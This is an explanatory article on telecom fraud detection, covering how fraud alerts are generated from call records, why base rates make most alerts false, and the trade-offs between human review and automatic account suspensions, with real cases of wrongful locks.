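# Human approval of AI fraud alerts in telecom: flagging suspicious activity and acting on customer accounts

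## Telecom fraud, and the difference between flagging it and acting on it

Telecom fraud is the use of a telephone network to get service without paying, or to take money from the people and companies it connects. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history by three AT&T statisticians, traces modern telecom fraud to the 1950s, when AT&T began to let callers dial long distance themselves. It explains that callers who no longer had to deceive a human operator could automate the deception.

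Operators look for fraud with a fraud management system, software that scores activity, raises alerts and tracks cases. Much of its data comes from call detail records, each of which logs who called whom, when and for how long. In this field, a "transaction" can be a call, a prepaid top-up, a change of SIM card, a handset order or a payment, and a fraudster can abuse any of them.

An operator can set its software to flag suspicious activity for an employee to review, or to act on the customer by barring calls or suspending the line. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of the employee's time, while a mistaken suspension can leave a shop without a telephone.

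### The main frauds

In subscription fraud, someone signs up for service with no intention of paying, under a real name or a stolen one. The operator loses the cost of the calls and often an expensive handset, and the fraudster may be able to use both until the first bill goes unpaid. Every call on the line is fraudulent, so there is no legitimate call history to compare it with. *Telecomms sector under attack as fraud surges* (Gibson, 2026) reports that an industry body counted 14,897 cases in South Africa in the year to April 2026, about four times as many as the year before. The average loss fell by three quarters, to about R13,400, but losses still totalled R198.9 million.

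Hacking of business phone systems moves much faster. An office's private branch exchange, or PBX, links its phones to each other and to the outside network. An intruder who guesses a voicemail password or finds a badly configured connection can place calls through it at the firm's expense. TransNexus' *International premium rate number market*, a vendor's white paper, describes a Maryland doctor's office that was billed $2 million after one weekend and a Florida estate agency that was billed $600,000 for a little over 2,000 calls on a Saturday. The customer can end up with the debt. Becker and colleagues say the owner of a hacked voicemail system, who sets its security policy, is legally liable for calls made through it.

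Someone who uses an estate agency's phones to make 2,000 calls to Somalia, Guinea and Azerbaijan is usually committing international revenue share fraud, in which the fraudster takes a cut of the price of each call. Sahin and Francillon (2021) explain the mechanism in *Understanding and Detecting International Revenue Share Fraud*. An international call passes through several carriers, each of which keeps part of the price and pays the next one to carry the call onward. A dishonest carrier attracts traffic by advertising a cheap route to some country, but instead of delivering the calls, it diverts them to a company that advertises "premium" numbers. In their example, a victim pays one dollar for a call, of which the fraudster who dialled gets ten cents and the carriers and number provider keep the rest. The fraudster therefore wants as many minutes as possible before anyone notices, and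 often works at weekends, when the operator's fraud team is slower to respond. Fraudsters make these calls through hacked PBXs or with SIM cards obtained through subscription fraud.

Fraudsters use SIM swaps to get into a customer's other accounts. They get the operator to move the victim's number to a SIM card they hold, then receive the codes that the victim's bank sends by text. The money leaves the bank account, so the phone bill may look normal. Reported numbers are small. Gibson's figures for South Africa include 383 cases and R4.26 million in losses, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), counted 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025, compared with more than 191,000 for phishing and spoofing.

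SIM boxes hurt operators more than customers. A SIM box is a device holding many SIM cards that takes international calls arriving over the internet and places them again as local mobile calls. The fraudulent carrier pays the local rate instead of the international fee and keeps the difference, which the destination operator loses for as long as the cards keep working. *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $3.11 billion in losses for 2021. According to the paper, callers also suffer from slow connections and an overloaded network, and some companies use the same equipment legitimately to cut costs or automate calls.

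Carrier billing charges purchases to the phone bill, and mobile money ties a stored balance to the phone number. Within minutes, someone who has taken over a line can buy digital goods for resale, or send the balance to an accomplice who withdraws it as cash. Whether the customer or the operator bears the loss depends on who refunds whom.

### How large the losses are

Vendors take their figure for industry-wide losses from the *Global Fraud Loss Survey 2025 Report* by the Communications Fraud Control Association, a non-profit with members from operators, banks, technology vendors and law enforcement. *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026*, a summary of the survey by the vendor TNS, gives the worldwide loss as $41.82 billion for 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. The largest item is subscription fraud under a true or stolen identity, at $5.31 billion. Sign-ups by people who never meant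 to pay follow at $4.89 billion, and account takeover comes to $4.73 billion.

CFCA bases its total on fraud managers' estimates rather than adding up actual losses. It called the method a "Panel of Experts Survey" in its *2013 Global Fraud Loss Survey* (2013), which 93 providers answered. Eric Priezkalns, who runs the trade news site Commsrisk, published the formula for the 2019 edition there in *A Breakdown of the CFCA Fraud Survey Results*. Respondents choose a band for fraud losses, such as 1 to 2% of revenue. CFCA takes the midpoint of each band, weights it by the share and size of the companies that chose it, and multiplies the result by global telecom revenue. In 2019 this gave 1.74% of revenue, or $28.3 billion.

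That number came from a small sample. In Commsrisk's *How Many Telcos Did the CFCA Global Fraud Survey?*, Priezkalns inferred that 61 operators had answered one question because all the percentages given for it were multiples of 1.64. More than 55% of responses came from Western Europe and North America, and about 10% from Asia. Commsrisk has also pointed out that respondents to these surveys have tended to put their own losses below 1% of revenue while guessing higher for other operators. The total also combines money stolen from customers with money lost by operators.

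Priezkalns has led a rival association and writes with open hostility, but the objection about bands holds regardless. If respondents told CFCA only "between 1 and 2%" in 2019, the loss was between about $16 billion and $33 billion. CFCA may have improved its method since, but Kouam and colleagues could not check the 2023 edition because the full report is not public. Until someone can check the method, $41.82 billion is best read as "tens of billions", and the 7% rise since 2023 is too small to show that fraud is growing.

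### One case, from record to reversal

In an invented example, the manager of a small furniture importer starts calling a port agent in Vietnam at 18:40 on a Friday about a stranded container. A colleague at another desk starts calling too. The operator stores a call detail record for each call when it ends.

At 19:05 the fraud management system raises an alert, an automated notice that some activity looks like fraud. The next section explains how the software generates alerts. An alert alone changes nothing for the customer. The system raises a second alert because the calls are outside office hours, then groups both into a case, which holds all the alerts and notes about one customer or line for a reviewer to read.

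An analyst opens the case at 19:40. The firm has made almost no international calls in two years, and now there are a dozen in an hour, some of them overlapping. The analyst rings the office, gets voicemail, and at 19:50 decides to bar international calls. The review delay is the time between the alert and this decision, in this case 45 minutes. The bar takes effect at 19:52. The bar is an account action, which is any step that changes what a customer can do, from barring some calls to closing the account.

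The manager's next call to Vietnam fails. This is the first effect the customer notices, because everything before it happened inside the operator's systems. The manager rings customer service, passes an identity check and explains about the container. At 20:30 the analyst lifts the bar and closes the case as a false alarm. The bar on the importer lasted 38 minutes and was a wrongful action, meaning an account action taken against a customer who was not committing fraud.

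The operator's software could instead have barred international calls at 19:05 without waiting for an analyst. That would have been a hold, which is a short, limited and reversible account action that lasts until a person has reviewed the case. A hold is less severe than a suspension, but it is still an account action, and the manager's calls would have started to fail before anyone at the operator had looked at the case.

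Either the customer or the operator may notice fraud first, depending on the type. The victim of a SIM swap may notice when their phone loses its signal, and may be the one who tells the operator. Becker and colleagues describe how AT&T's analysts would contact a business whose PBX looked compromised, advise it on securing the equipment and offer to block traffic in the meantime, so the customer knew about the block before it took effect.

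### Rare fraud and frequent false alarms

The importer's bad evening is not a freak result. Fraud is rare, and rarity alone can fill an analyst's queue with innocent people.

Two terms make this exact. The base rate is the share of all accounts or transactions that are fraudulent. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud. Suppose an operator has a million lines and one in a thousand is fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose its software flags 90% of the fraudulent lines and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It then raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of fraud the software detects and f the share of honest lines it flags by mistake, then

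precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

which here comes to about 8%. An operator that suspended every flagged line would cut off eleven innocent customers for each fraudster. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, an account by engineers at Lucent and Bell Labs, make the same point in words: where fraud is a small part of traffic, a system may be much likelier to annoy a legitimate customer than to catch a criminal.

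Better detection helps less than one might expect. Sahin and Francillon tested a method on call records from a small European operator, and it wrongly flagged 0.28% of legitimate calls. Replacing the 1% in the example with 0.28% gives a precision of only about 24%, though the comparison is loose because they counted calls rather than lines. In the 2019 CFCA survey, operators reported that anywhere from 2% to 95% of alarms were false, and 95% was the most common answer. Commsrisk suspected guesswork, since nobody answered 93%, 94%, 96% or 97%.

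### Waiting and acting at once

So an operator that acts on every alert will harm innocent customers, possibly many, while one that waits for a person to review each alert lets real fraud continue in the meantime. If an intruder had been calling Vietnam through the importer's PBX, the first records might have looked much the same. The Maryland doctor's bill averaged nearly $700 a minute over 48 hours, and at that rate a 45-minute review delay would cost about $31,000.

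Becker and colleagues favor human review. They argue that the same calling pattern can be fraud for one customer and ordinary use for another, and that an experienced analyst can often tell which. If an analyst checks each alert, they add, the software can simply offer clues, whereas it would have to be perfect if it shut down business lines by itself. They concede that the analyst must be available quickly. Mobileum's *What Is Telecom Fraud Management?* argues the opposite, that some frauds generate heavy traffic within minutes and leave no time for manual intervention. Mobileum sells fraud software and has an interest in saying so. The weekend bills support its claim for hacked PBXs, but not for a fraudulent subscription that costs R13,400, where an hour's delay may matter very little.

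Acting fast and broadly can also hurt people and companies that had no part in the fraud. After fraudsters hijacked number ranges belonging to Pacific Island countries in 2005, some operators elsewhere blocked all calls to the islands. According to Sahin and Francillon, callers in parts of the world could no longer reach the islands, and the islands' operators lost much of their income from incoming calls.

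### Two kinds of human control

Arguments about whether "a human is in the loop" often go wrong because the phrase covers two arrangements. In case-by-case approval, a person decides on each account action before it takes effect, as the analyst did with the importer. In programme oversight, people configure, monitor and correct an automatic blocking system without approving each block.

The volume of suspicious calls often determines whether a person can approve each action. Belgium's five largest operators blocked or anonymised some 103 million suspicious calls in the first half of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Belgian operators block 103 mln fraud calls in H1* (2026). That is six or seven calls every second, too many for staff to approve one at a time. Stopping a single call is also a much less drastic step than suspending the line it came from, so an operator can sensibly let software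 block calls and still send suspensions to an analyst.

Industry statistics tend not to separate flagging from acting. TNS reports that all the operators in the 2025 CFCA survey use a fraud management system with some automation, and that 75% use machine learning or AI to detect fraud, up from 38% in 2023. Neither figure shows how many operators let the software bar or suspend a customer, because "automation" can mean automatic alerts or automatic blocks. An operator with only programme oversight can truthfully tell the furniture importer that people supervise its blocking system, even if none of them has looked at the importer's calls.

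## How call and account records become fraud alerts

Fraud detection starts with records that operators mostly collect for other purposes. Operators create call detail records to bill calls, and each record holds little beyond the basic facts of the call and a few flags such as "toll-free". The software has to estimate from these fields whether the account holder made the call and intends to pay for it.

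Becker and colleagues point out that the billing record of a call becomes available only after the call ends, even where the network sends records in real time. In one fraud they illustrate, many of the calls lasted 45 minutes, so a detector that relied on billing records would have had no record of the first of these until 45 minutes after it began. Signalling data, the messages that network equipment exchanges to set up a call, can show a call as it begins.

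AT&T's 1998 fraud management system is unusually well documented because the statisticians who built it published descriptions of it. Operators have since added new methods, but the steps from record to alert are much the same.

### Fixed thresholds

Early systems counted the calls and minutes on each line and raised an alert when either exceeded a set limit within a set period. With a one-hour period, fraud ran for an average of 30 minutes before the software could react. Using the same limits for every customer was a more serious problem, because a limit low enough to catch fraud on a small shop's line would constantly trigger alerts at a large company.

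AT&T's first remedy was to add separate limits for each combination of hour, day of the week and country called. With 24 hours, 7 days and 180 countries, there are 30,240 combinations. One early AT&T system had about 30,000 thresholds, which were hard to manage and still did not distinguish one customer from another. Two firms calling Vietnam at seven on a Friday evening would face the same limit, even if one of them did so every week. Cahill and colleagues note that raising a limit to avoid flagging a busy customer also lets more fraud through.

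### A profile for each customer

AT&T's statisticians began work on an alternative in 1995. They gave each phone number its own profile, called a signature. Each signature took up about 500 bytes and summarised how often the customer called, on which days, at what hours and for how long, and which countries and numbers they called most.

In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) show why a customer's own history matters. Suppose half of an operator's customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and criminals use copies of the New Yorkers' phones in Los Angeles and copies of the Los Angeles customers' phones in New York. In the pooled records, a call from Los Angeles is no more suspicious than one from New York. The software can detect the fraud only by comparing each call's location with where that customer usually calls from.

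To avoid rereading a customer's whole history at every call, AT&T's software updated the profile with an exponentially weighted moving average:

new value = θ × D + (1 − θ) × old value

The old value is the profile's current value for a feature, such as the share of calls that go abroad. D is the value from the latest call. The weight θ (theta), between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest call counts.

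Suppose 2% of the furniture importer's calls have gone abroad and θ is 0.05. The manager makes one international call, so D is 1, and the new value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9%. If the next call is domestic, D is 0 and the value falls to 6.6%. Cahill and colleagues calculate that with a θ of 0.05, a call made ten calls ago still counts about 60% as much as the latest one. AT&T used a smaller θ for lines with heavy traffic, so that one busy day would not outweigh the customer's history.

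With this method, an intruder's calls could also soon look normal. If every call updated the profile, a dozen calls to Vietnam in a row would raise the importer's international share from 2% to 47%. AT&T's system therefore compared each call with two profiles, the customer's own and a general profile of fraudulent calling. It updated the customer's profile only with calls that looked more like the customer's usual calls than like fraud.

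A new line has no call history to compare with, so AT&T's software used the first two calls to pick a starting profile from a ready-made set. Cahill and colleagues, who built similar profiles at Lucent and Bell Labs, based their starting profiles on honest customers' calls. They explain that this made it possible to detect subscription fraud.

### From suspicious calls to an alert

Cahill and colleagues give a formula for comparing a call with the two profiles:

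call score = log(F / A)

A call's score is the natural logarithm of F/A, where F is the probability of such a call under the fraud profile and A is its probability under the customer's own profile. Suppose 5% of fraudulent calls resemble an importer's Friday evening call to Vietnam, but only 0.1% of the importer's own calls do. The ratio is 50 and the score is 3.9, which is evidence of fraud. For a coffee trader, a fifth of whose calls are to Vietnam at that hour, the ratio is 0.25 and the score is −1.4, so the same call is evidence against it.

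One call is rarely enough evidence of fraud. Fawcett and Provost, who worked at the telephone company NYNEX, could not classify single calls well enough to catch much fraud without too many false alarms, so they judged each account on a full day of calls.

AT&T kept a running fraud score for each number. Suspicious calls raised the score, the software lowered it every day, and the system issued an alert when the score crossed a threshold. Suppose each suspicious call adds 3.9 points, the score halves overnight and the threshold is 10. The importer's third call to Vietnam takes the score to 11.7 and triggers an alert. Someone who makes a single odd call, perhaps to a relative on holiday, has a score of about 2 the next day and 1 the day after.

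### Linked numbers and merged alerts

AT&T also kept, for each phone number, a short list of the numbers that exchanged the most calls with it. The company used these lists to catch owners of adult chat lines who ordered toll-free numbers while posing as florists or sweet shops, left the bill unpaid and started again under another name. The chat lines' regular callers followed them to each new number, so AT&T could easily spot a supposed florist whose callers had all used the last fraudulent line.

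The statisticians built this idea into a "guilt by association" module, which raised a number's fraud score if it was in contact with known fraudulent accounts. They acknowledged that people who called the chat lines were not necessarily fraudsters. Such a link justifies reviewing the account, but it is weak grounds for cutting anyone off, because people do not control who calls them.

These methods ran alongside many simpler ones, such as an alert for a single very long call. Some of the best performers were lists of known bad numbers. When several detectors raised alerts about the same number, the system merged them into one case, and its case manager could rank cases by the type of fraud and how likely it was. AT&T's analysts decided whether each case was fraud, and the company used their findings to tune the detectors.

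Merging the importer's two alerts saves an analyst from opening the file twice, but it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Both alerts, one for calling abroad and one for calling out of hours, came from the same dozen calls, and one stranded container explains both. An alert based on different data, such as a recent change of SIM card, would have added more evidence.

### What operators and researchers use now

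AT&T's staff chose most of their rules by hand. A machine learning model instead learns how to combine the evidence by training on past cases that people have labelled as fraudulent or honest. Most operators in the latest industry survey report using this kind of tool. Much of the data is unchanged. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes call detail records and similar metadata as the basis of much telecom fraud research.

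A typical example is the SIM box detector in *Classification of SIM Box Fraud Detection Using Support Vector Machine* (Elmi, Sallehuddin and colleagues, 2014). It reduces each subscriber's calls to nine figures, including the number of calls in a day, the number of different people called, the minutes used after midnight and the number of incoming calls. A model trained on such figures can detect a suspicious combination even when no single figure is suspicious, and nobody has to maintain 30,000 thresholds. However, it learns only from past fraud that someone has labelled correctly.

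Graph methods extend guilt by association from a number's immediate contacts to a whole network of accounts. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) describes a system in live use, though not specifically in telecoms. It merges accounts joined by definite links, compares the merged groups by their pattern of connections, and then searches for dense clusters that may be fraud rings. On 25 million accounts, it doubled the coverage of definite links alone. Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014), in *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, argue that such methods are also harder to fool, because a fraudster who can fake a location or a login time still cannot see the whole network and so cannot easily blend into it. An extended family or a small firm can also form a tight cluster, so the reason for a cluster still needs to be checked.

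SIM boxes have led researchers to look for detection methods that don't use call records. Kouam and colleagues put the average accuracy of detectors based on call records at 94.5%, but warn that newer boxes imitate human behaviour well enough to evade them. According to *Bypass Fraud Detection* (Ighneiwa and Mohamed, 2017), the boxes use their SIM cards in shifts, send texts between them, and restrict each card to a "family list" of numbers. Fraudsters also swap cards between devices in different places so that the supposed customer appears to travel.

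Kouam and colleagues developed a way to detect SIM boxes from how long they take to authenticate on a network. To make a SIM card appear to move, a fraudster leaves it in a central rack and connects it over the internet to an antenna elsewhere. When a device joins the network, the network sends a challenge that only the SIM card can answer. In an ordinary phone the challenge travels a few centimetres, but with a remote card it has to cross the internet and the answer has to come back. The team compared seven SIM box appliances with 12 phones and found that authentication took up to 23 times as long on the boxes. Fraudsters cannot remove this delay simply by changing how they place calls. However, the test cannot distinguish fraudulent from legal use, so it would also flag companies that use SIM boxes legally.

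None of this data includes what the caller said, which is often what makes a call a scam. *Advanced Real-Time Fraud Detection Using RAG-Based LLMs* (2025) applies language models to this problem, and *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* works directly from speech. These methods could catch a scammer who calls from an ordinary line and pretends to be from the bank. But they require software to process private conversations, and Kouam and colleagues doubt that operators could monitor the audio of every local call, because of both privacy and scale.

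### Why a 98.7% accurate detector is usually wrong when it raises an alert

Ighneiwa and Mohamed give no figures for the system they built, but they cite a neural network that detected SIM boxes with 98.7% accuracy and only 20 false positives. That result comes from the Malaysian team behind the nine-figure detector. The team's data covered 6,415 subscribers at a single cell site in early 2012, of whom 2,126, or about one in three, were fraudulent.

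The network wrongly flagged 20 of the 4,289 honest subscribers in that data, a false alarm rate of 0.47%. It caught 2,063 of the fraudulent subscribers and missed 63, so 99% of its alerts in this sample were correct. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other nine.

That figure depends on fraud being very common. In the earlier invented example, one line in 1,000 was fraudulent and the detector caught 90% of the fraud. If the operator had 10 million lines and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, close to the Malaysian one, the detector would raise 9,000 true alerts and 49,950 false ones, a precision of about 15%. With the same share of fraud and its measured error rates, the Malaysian network's precision would fall from 99% to about 17%.

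The hypothetical detector is still 99.5% accurate, because it correctly leaves nearly ten million honest customers alone. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging whether an operator can safely act on an alert. To make nine in ten alerts correct at the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut false alarms from 49,950 to 1,000, or about one for every 10,000 honest customers.

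Operators and researchers can misunderstand each other because "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of honest accounts that are flagged or the share of investigated cases that are not fraud. Cahill and colleagues give the example of a system that wrongly flags 100 of a million honest accounts, a rate of 0.01%. If analysts investigate 20 cases and only eight are fraud, the operator may feel that the real rate is 60%, and both figures can be correct for the same system.

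Test conditions can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Elmi and colleagues tried 240 versions of their network, the least accurate of which scored 56.1%, and reported the best. In a later account of the same work, *Detecting SIM Box Fraud by Using Support Vector Machine*, Sallehuddin, Ibrahim and colleagues (2015) describe removing 134 subscribers with extreme numbers of calls, although their results still add up to all 6,415. If those subscribers were removed, the test lost some of its hardest cases, since the paper notes that unusually heavy users may be a company's best customers.

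*An Efficient Machine Learning-based Framework for Detection and Prevention of Frauds* (Hegde and Shah, 2026) reports 99.9% accuracy on records of 101,174 customers, 8.7% of them fraudulent, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a live network. Hegde and Shah created artificial fraud cases by blending real ones before they divided the data into training and test sets, so a test case could be a near copy of a training case. The results table also covers 300,000 cases, about three times the number of customers.

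Elmi and colleagues considered a missed fraud worse than a false alarm because staff could investigate a flagged subscriber, while a missed fraud would stay hidden. They did not propose cutting people off automatically, and their reasoning would not hold without the investigation.

Even a small error rate affects many people at national scale. According to Free Press Journal's *DoT's AI-Powered Crackdown Disconnects 88 Lakh Suspicious Mobile Connections* (2026), India's telecom department has disconnected 8.8 million lines with the help of ASTR, an AI tool. If 1% of those lines belonged to honest customers, the department disconnected 88,000 by mistake.

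### What a score of 0.8 should mean

Many detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each alert. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of all alerts scored 0.8 turn out to be fraud. A detector can rank every fraudster above every honest customer and still be badly calibrated. AT&T's running score was not a probability, since it rose and fell with the calls.

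Artificially balanced training data is a common cause of the problem. Suppose a model trained on data that is half fraud gives a calling pattern a score of 0.8, meaning that the pattern belonged to four fraudulent lines for every honest one. On a real network with 999 honest lines for each fraudulent one, the same pattern would belong to four fraudulent lines for every 999 honest ones, so the true chance of fraud is about 0.4%.

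A score can also be right for one group and wrong for another. Fawcett and Provost give a rule that classifies a night call from the Bronx as fraudulent with a certainty of 0.89, meaning that 89% of matching calls on the one account that produced the rule were fraudulent. The rule would make no sense for a customer who lives in the Bronx.

An operator can correct for the difference in fraud rates, and can check calibration by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group were fraud. These counts are reliable only if staff follow up on the alerts. If the software automatically suspends an honest customer's line and the customer moves to a competitor without complaining, the operator may wrongly count the case as fraud. Staff therefore need to investigate a sample of cases at every score, including low ones. Calibration matters most when an operator uses scores to choose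 an action, as described in a later section, because that choice depends on the actual probability of fraud. Even with good calibration, about 200 of every 1,000 lines scored 0.8 belong to honest customers.

### How fraudsters find the threshold

Fraudsters can learn where the limits are by watching when they get blocked. Becker and colleagues describe callers who kept their calls short at first and lengthened them when nothing happened. By the time the operator stepped in, the callers had a good idea of its threshold. With the invented score above, a fraudster who makes one suspicious call a day stays at or below 7.8 points and never triggers an alert, while one who makes two a day triggers it on the second day. Anyone with a few prepaid SIM cards could find this limit within a week.

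Fraudsters cannot see an alert, but they can learn from a block what triggered it. An automatic block at a fixed threshold reveals the most, because it comes promptly and at the same point every time. When an analyst decides whether to act, the delay varies and some alerts lead to no action, so the fraudster learns less from each attempt. This is a modest advantage of human review, and an operator could get some of it by varying its automatic thresholds.

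Fear of such probing also limits what outsiders can learn about detectors. Ighneiwa and Mohamed say they withheld details of their detector in case fraudsters used them. This is understandable, but it means readers cannot check their claim that the detector is "very efficient". An operator can test its own detector on recent cases, and has to keep doing so because fraudsters who find a threshold change their behaviour, and last year's error rates no longer apply.

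## What an operator can do to an account, and how each step is undone

Once a fraud management system raises an alert, the operator has many options between ignoring it and closing the account. The table lists ten, roughly from mildest to most severe. A note on file and a warning don't affect the customer's service, and every later step is an account action. The times in the third column run from when an employee decides to undo the step. Getting that decision can take the customer far longer.

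| Action | What the customer loses | How fast the operator can undo it | What it cannot restore | Frauds it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on file | Nothing at first | At once | Decisions that staff have already based on the note | None directly; it helps staff recognise repeat fraud |
| Warning to the customer | A little time and some peace of mind | At once, with a correction | A genuine call the customer hung up on | Scam calls, SIM swaps, account takeover |
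| Extra identity check | Minutes, or all access if they lack the right documents | As soon as they pass | An order they gave up on | SIM swaps, account takeover, sign-ups under a stolen name |
| Refusing one transaction | That call, top-up, order or payment | Minutes; the customer tries again | A payment deadline | Handset fraud, carrier billing and mobile money theft |
| Bar on international or premium calls | Calls to those numbers | Minutes | Missed business abroad | Revenue share fraud, including through a hacked PBX |
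| Hold on SIM changes | The ability to replace a lost or broken SIM | Minutes | Days without service if the old SIM is gone | SIM swaps |
| Suspending outgoing service | Calls and texts out, sometimes data | Minutes | Calls the customer needed to make | Revenue share fraud, SIM boxes, scam calling |
| Full suspension | Incoming calls and login codes as well | Minutes to hours | Missed calls, a lost job or contract | All of the above, and thieves receiving a victim's codes |
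| Termination | The number and the contract | Days, if the number is still free | A number that now belongs to someone else | Persistent subscription fraud, SIM boxes |
| Entry on a shared blacklist | Service from other companies, including banks | Days or more, since other companies must also act | Refused applications, payments missed during a freeze | Repeat fraud at another company |

The order is only rough, because the same step affects some customers more than others. Most people never notice a hold on SIM changes, but someone who has just lost their phone cannot get their number back until the hold ends.

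A harsher step does not always stop more fraud, so an operator that matches the step to the fraud can often use a milder one. After a SIM swap, the thief only needs to receive the bank's texts, so suspending outgoing calls does not stop the fraud. If someone hacks a firm's PBX, barring international and premium calls stops most of the loss and still lets the firm call its local customers.

### How the steps work in practice

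Even a note on an account can do harm later. Oracle's *Fraud Management in Siebel Communications*, a manual for software that customer service staff use to follow up alerts, gives the example of an employee checking whether an account has had other alerts in the past 12 months. If the analyst closed the furniture importer's case without recording that it was a false alarm, the alert over the stranded container could count against the firm the next time its account is flagged.

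Operators often warn the likely victim rather than the suspect. South Korea's three mobile carriers and Samsung offer apps that listen for signs of phishing and alert the user during the call. According to The Asia Business Daily, the analysis runs on the phone itself to reduce worries about leaked conversations. A user who gets a mistaken warning can ignore it and keep talking.

An extra identity check barely inconveniences an honest customer who can pass it, and skipping it can be expensive. Information Age's *Telstra ignored fraud warnings as customers lost $40k* (2026) reports that Telstra repeatedly failed to follow identity rules for SIM swaps. But the harm a check can do depends on what happens to customers who fail it. India's Department of Telecommunications (2026) says that the 8.8 million lines it disconnected had failed reverification. Some honest people fail such checks because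 they miss the message or lack the documents.

Operators can now block a whole line very quickly. According to Autodiary, the Korean operator KT used to need at least a day and a half to stop a criminal line after investigators asked, but can now block its outgoing calls immediately. The Asia Business Daily's *Police to Block Voice Phishing Numbers Within 10 Minutes* describes a national scheme based on public reports. A police-run centre analyses each reported number and, if it suspects a crime, asks the operators to block it. They block it for seven days, and after further analysis the number is permanently suspended. The seven-day block resembles a hold, though it is long for one. The article mentions no way for an innocent subscriber to get the number released.

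Oracle's manual also shows how a suspension can turn into a disconnection without any new evidence. In its example, a business owner based in Rome appears to make calls from San Francisco and Los Angeles within minutes of each other. The software identifies the phone as cloned and suspends the account until the customer confirms. An employee phones the owner, who has not been to Los Angeles for over two years, and arranges a new number. The strong evidence of cloning suggests that the owner is a victim, but he still loses his service and his old number.

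In the manual's flow chart, an employee disconnects a customer they cannot reach. The customer may be asleep, on a flight, or carrying only the phone that the operator has just suspended, so not answering is poor evidence of fraud. If suspending the account has already stopped the suspicious calls, the operator gains little by terminating it.

### What a customer loses with a phone line

Many websites let users reset a password with a link or code sent by text. Krebs on Security's *New T-Mobile Breach Affects 37 Million Accounts* (2023) says this has made phone numbers "de facto identity documents", and that losing a number can be devastating. The article mainly warns about thieves, but an operator that suspends a line by mistake also cuts the customer off from these codes.

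The best-documented example involved a suspicion of child abuse rather than fraud. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, named only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse images. Google disabled his account two days after he took them. His mobile service was with Google Fi, so he lost his phone number along with his email, contacts and photos. Without the number or the email address he could not receive the security codes for his other accounts, and was locked out of much of his online life.

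The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but the detective could not reach Mark because neither his phone number nor his email address worked. He learned of the investigation from a letter that December. Google rejected his first appeal without explanation, then rejected a second that included the police report. It stood by its decision and said a later search of the account had found another video it considered problematic.

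According to the newspaper, a human moderator would have looked at the photos before Google locked the account, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. Mark lost more than usual because one company provided both his email and his phone line. Most operators provide only the line, but a customer who loses it can still be locked out of other accounts that rely on texted codes.

Suspending a line can do even more harm when the customer uses mobile money, because they may be unable to spend or withdraw savings tied to the number until service is restored. Plumbers and delivery drivers also lose work while their number is dead. Someone waiting to hear about a job may miss the call, and the employer may ring the next candidate, a loss the operator cannot undo by restoring the line.

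A customer whose account is terminated may lose even the phone number. Operators usually keep a terminated number out of use for a time and then give it to someone else. After that, the former customer can get it back only if the operator takes it from the new holder, who will receive any login codes still sent to it.

Whether a suspended phone can call emergency services depends on the country. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *911 Service* requires mobile carriers to transmit all wireless 911 calls, regardless of the carriers' own checks on the caller. This covers phones with no service contract, so a customer can still call 911 after suspension or termination. In 2015, *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones*, from the country's telecoms regulator, the FCC, proposed ending the requirement for phones without service, but it was still in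 force in August 2026.

British providers must keep the emergency numbers 999 and 112 available even during power cuts and network failures, according to the government's *Communication providers ensuring telecom services are resilient*. But a British mobile needs an active SIM card to reach 999, though the card needs no credit. *You need a SIM card in your phone to dial 999* (2017), a blog post that quotes the regulator, Ofcom, says the rule was meant to reduce hoax calls. A bar on outgoing calls that leaves the card connected to the network should therefore leave 999 working. If the operator deactivates the card, the customer may be unable to call 999 from that phone until they get another card.

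In either country, an emergency operator may be unable to call back a phone that cannot take incoming calls. This is one reason to suspend only outgoing service when that is enough to stop the fraud.

### O2's repeated account locks

An employee's decision to restore access does not always last. ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 Locking Some UK Accounts for Unclear Security Reasons* (2026) describes the case of Sam, a customer of the British operator O2, which locked his online account on 1 May 2026. He contacted support several times before he reached the security team, which unlocked it. On 6 May he found it locked again. After the news site asked O2 about the case, O2 unlocked the account and locked it again within 24 hours. O2 then told the site that Sam had regained access, but he was still locked out. The company restored his access several hours later.

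Sam's details had probably leaked online. O2's software checks for compromised passwords, and each time staff unlocked the account, the software detected the same problem and locked it again. Sam had committed no fraud, so the lock was wrongful, but it had a sensible purpose, since a thief with his password might have been able to order a SIM card or a handset. The reversal failed because staff removed the lock without fixing the leaked password, and their decision apparently had no effect on the software's later checks.

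O2 had not told Sam why it locked the account. Once he knew, he added a passkey and a backup email address. If O2 had explained the problem on 1 May, he could have added them that day.

The lock affected Sam's online account, and ISPreview does not report that his phone stopped working, but he risked being unable to pay his bill online. Other customers told the site about waits of two weeks and nearly three months, and about getting different explanations each time they rang. One said the ombudsman had been unable to help. ISPreview thinks such cases are rare. O2 says that the locks prevent unauthorised access and affect only a small number of customers, but it gave no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many locks were necessary.

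### Flags passed to banks and other companies

If an operator's alert leads a bank to freeze an account, the operator may be unable to reverse the freeze.

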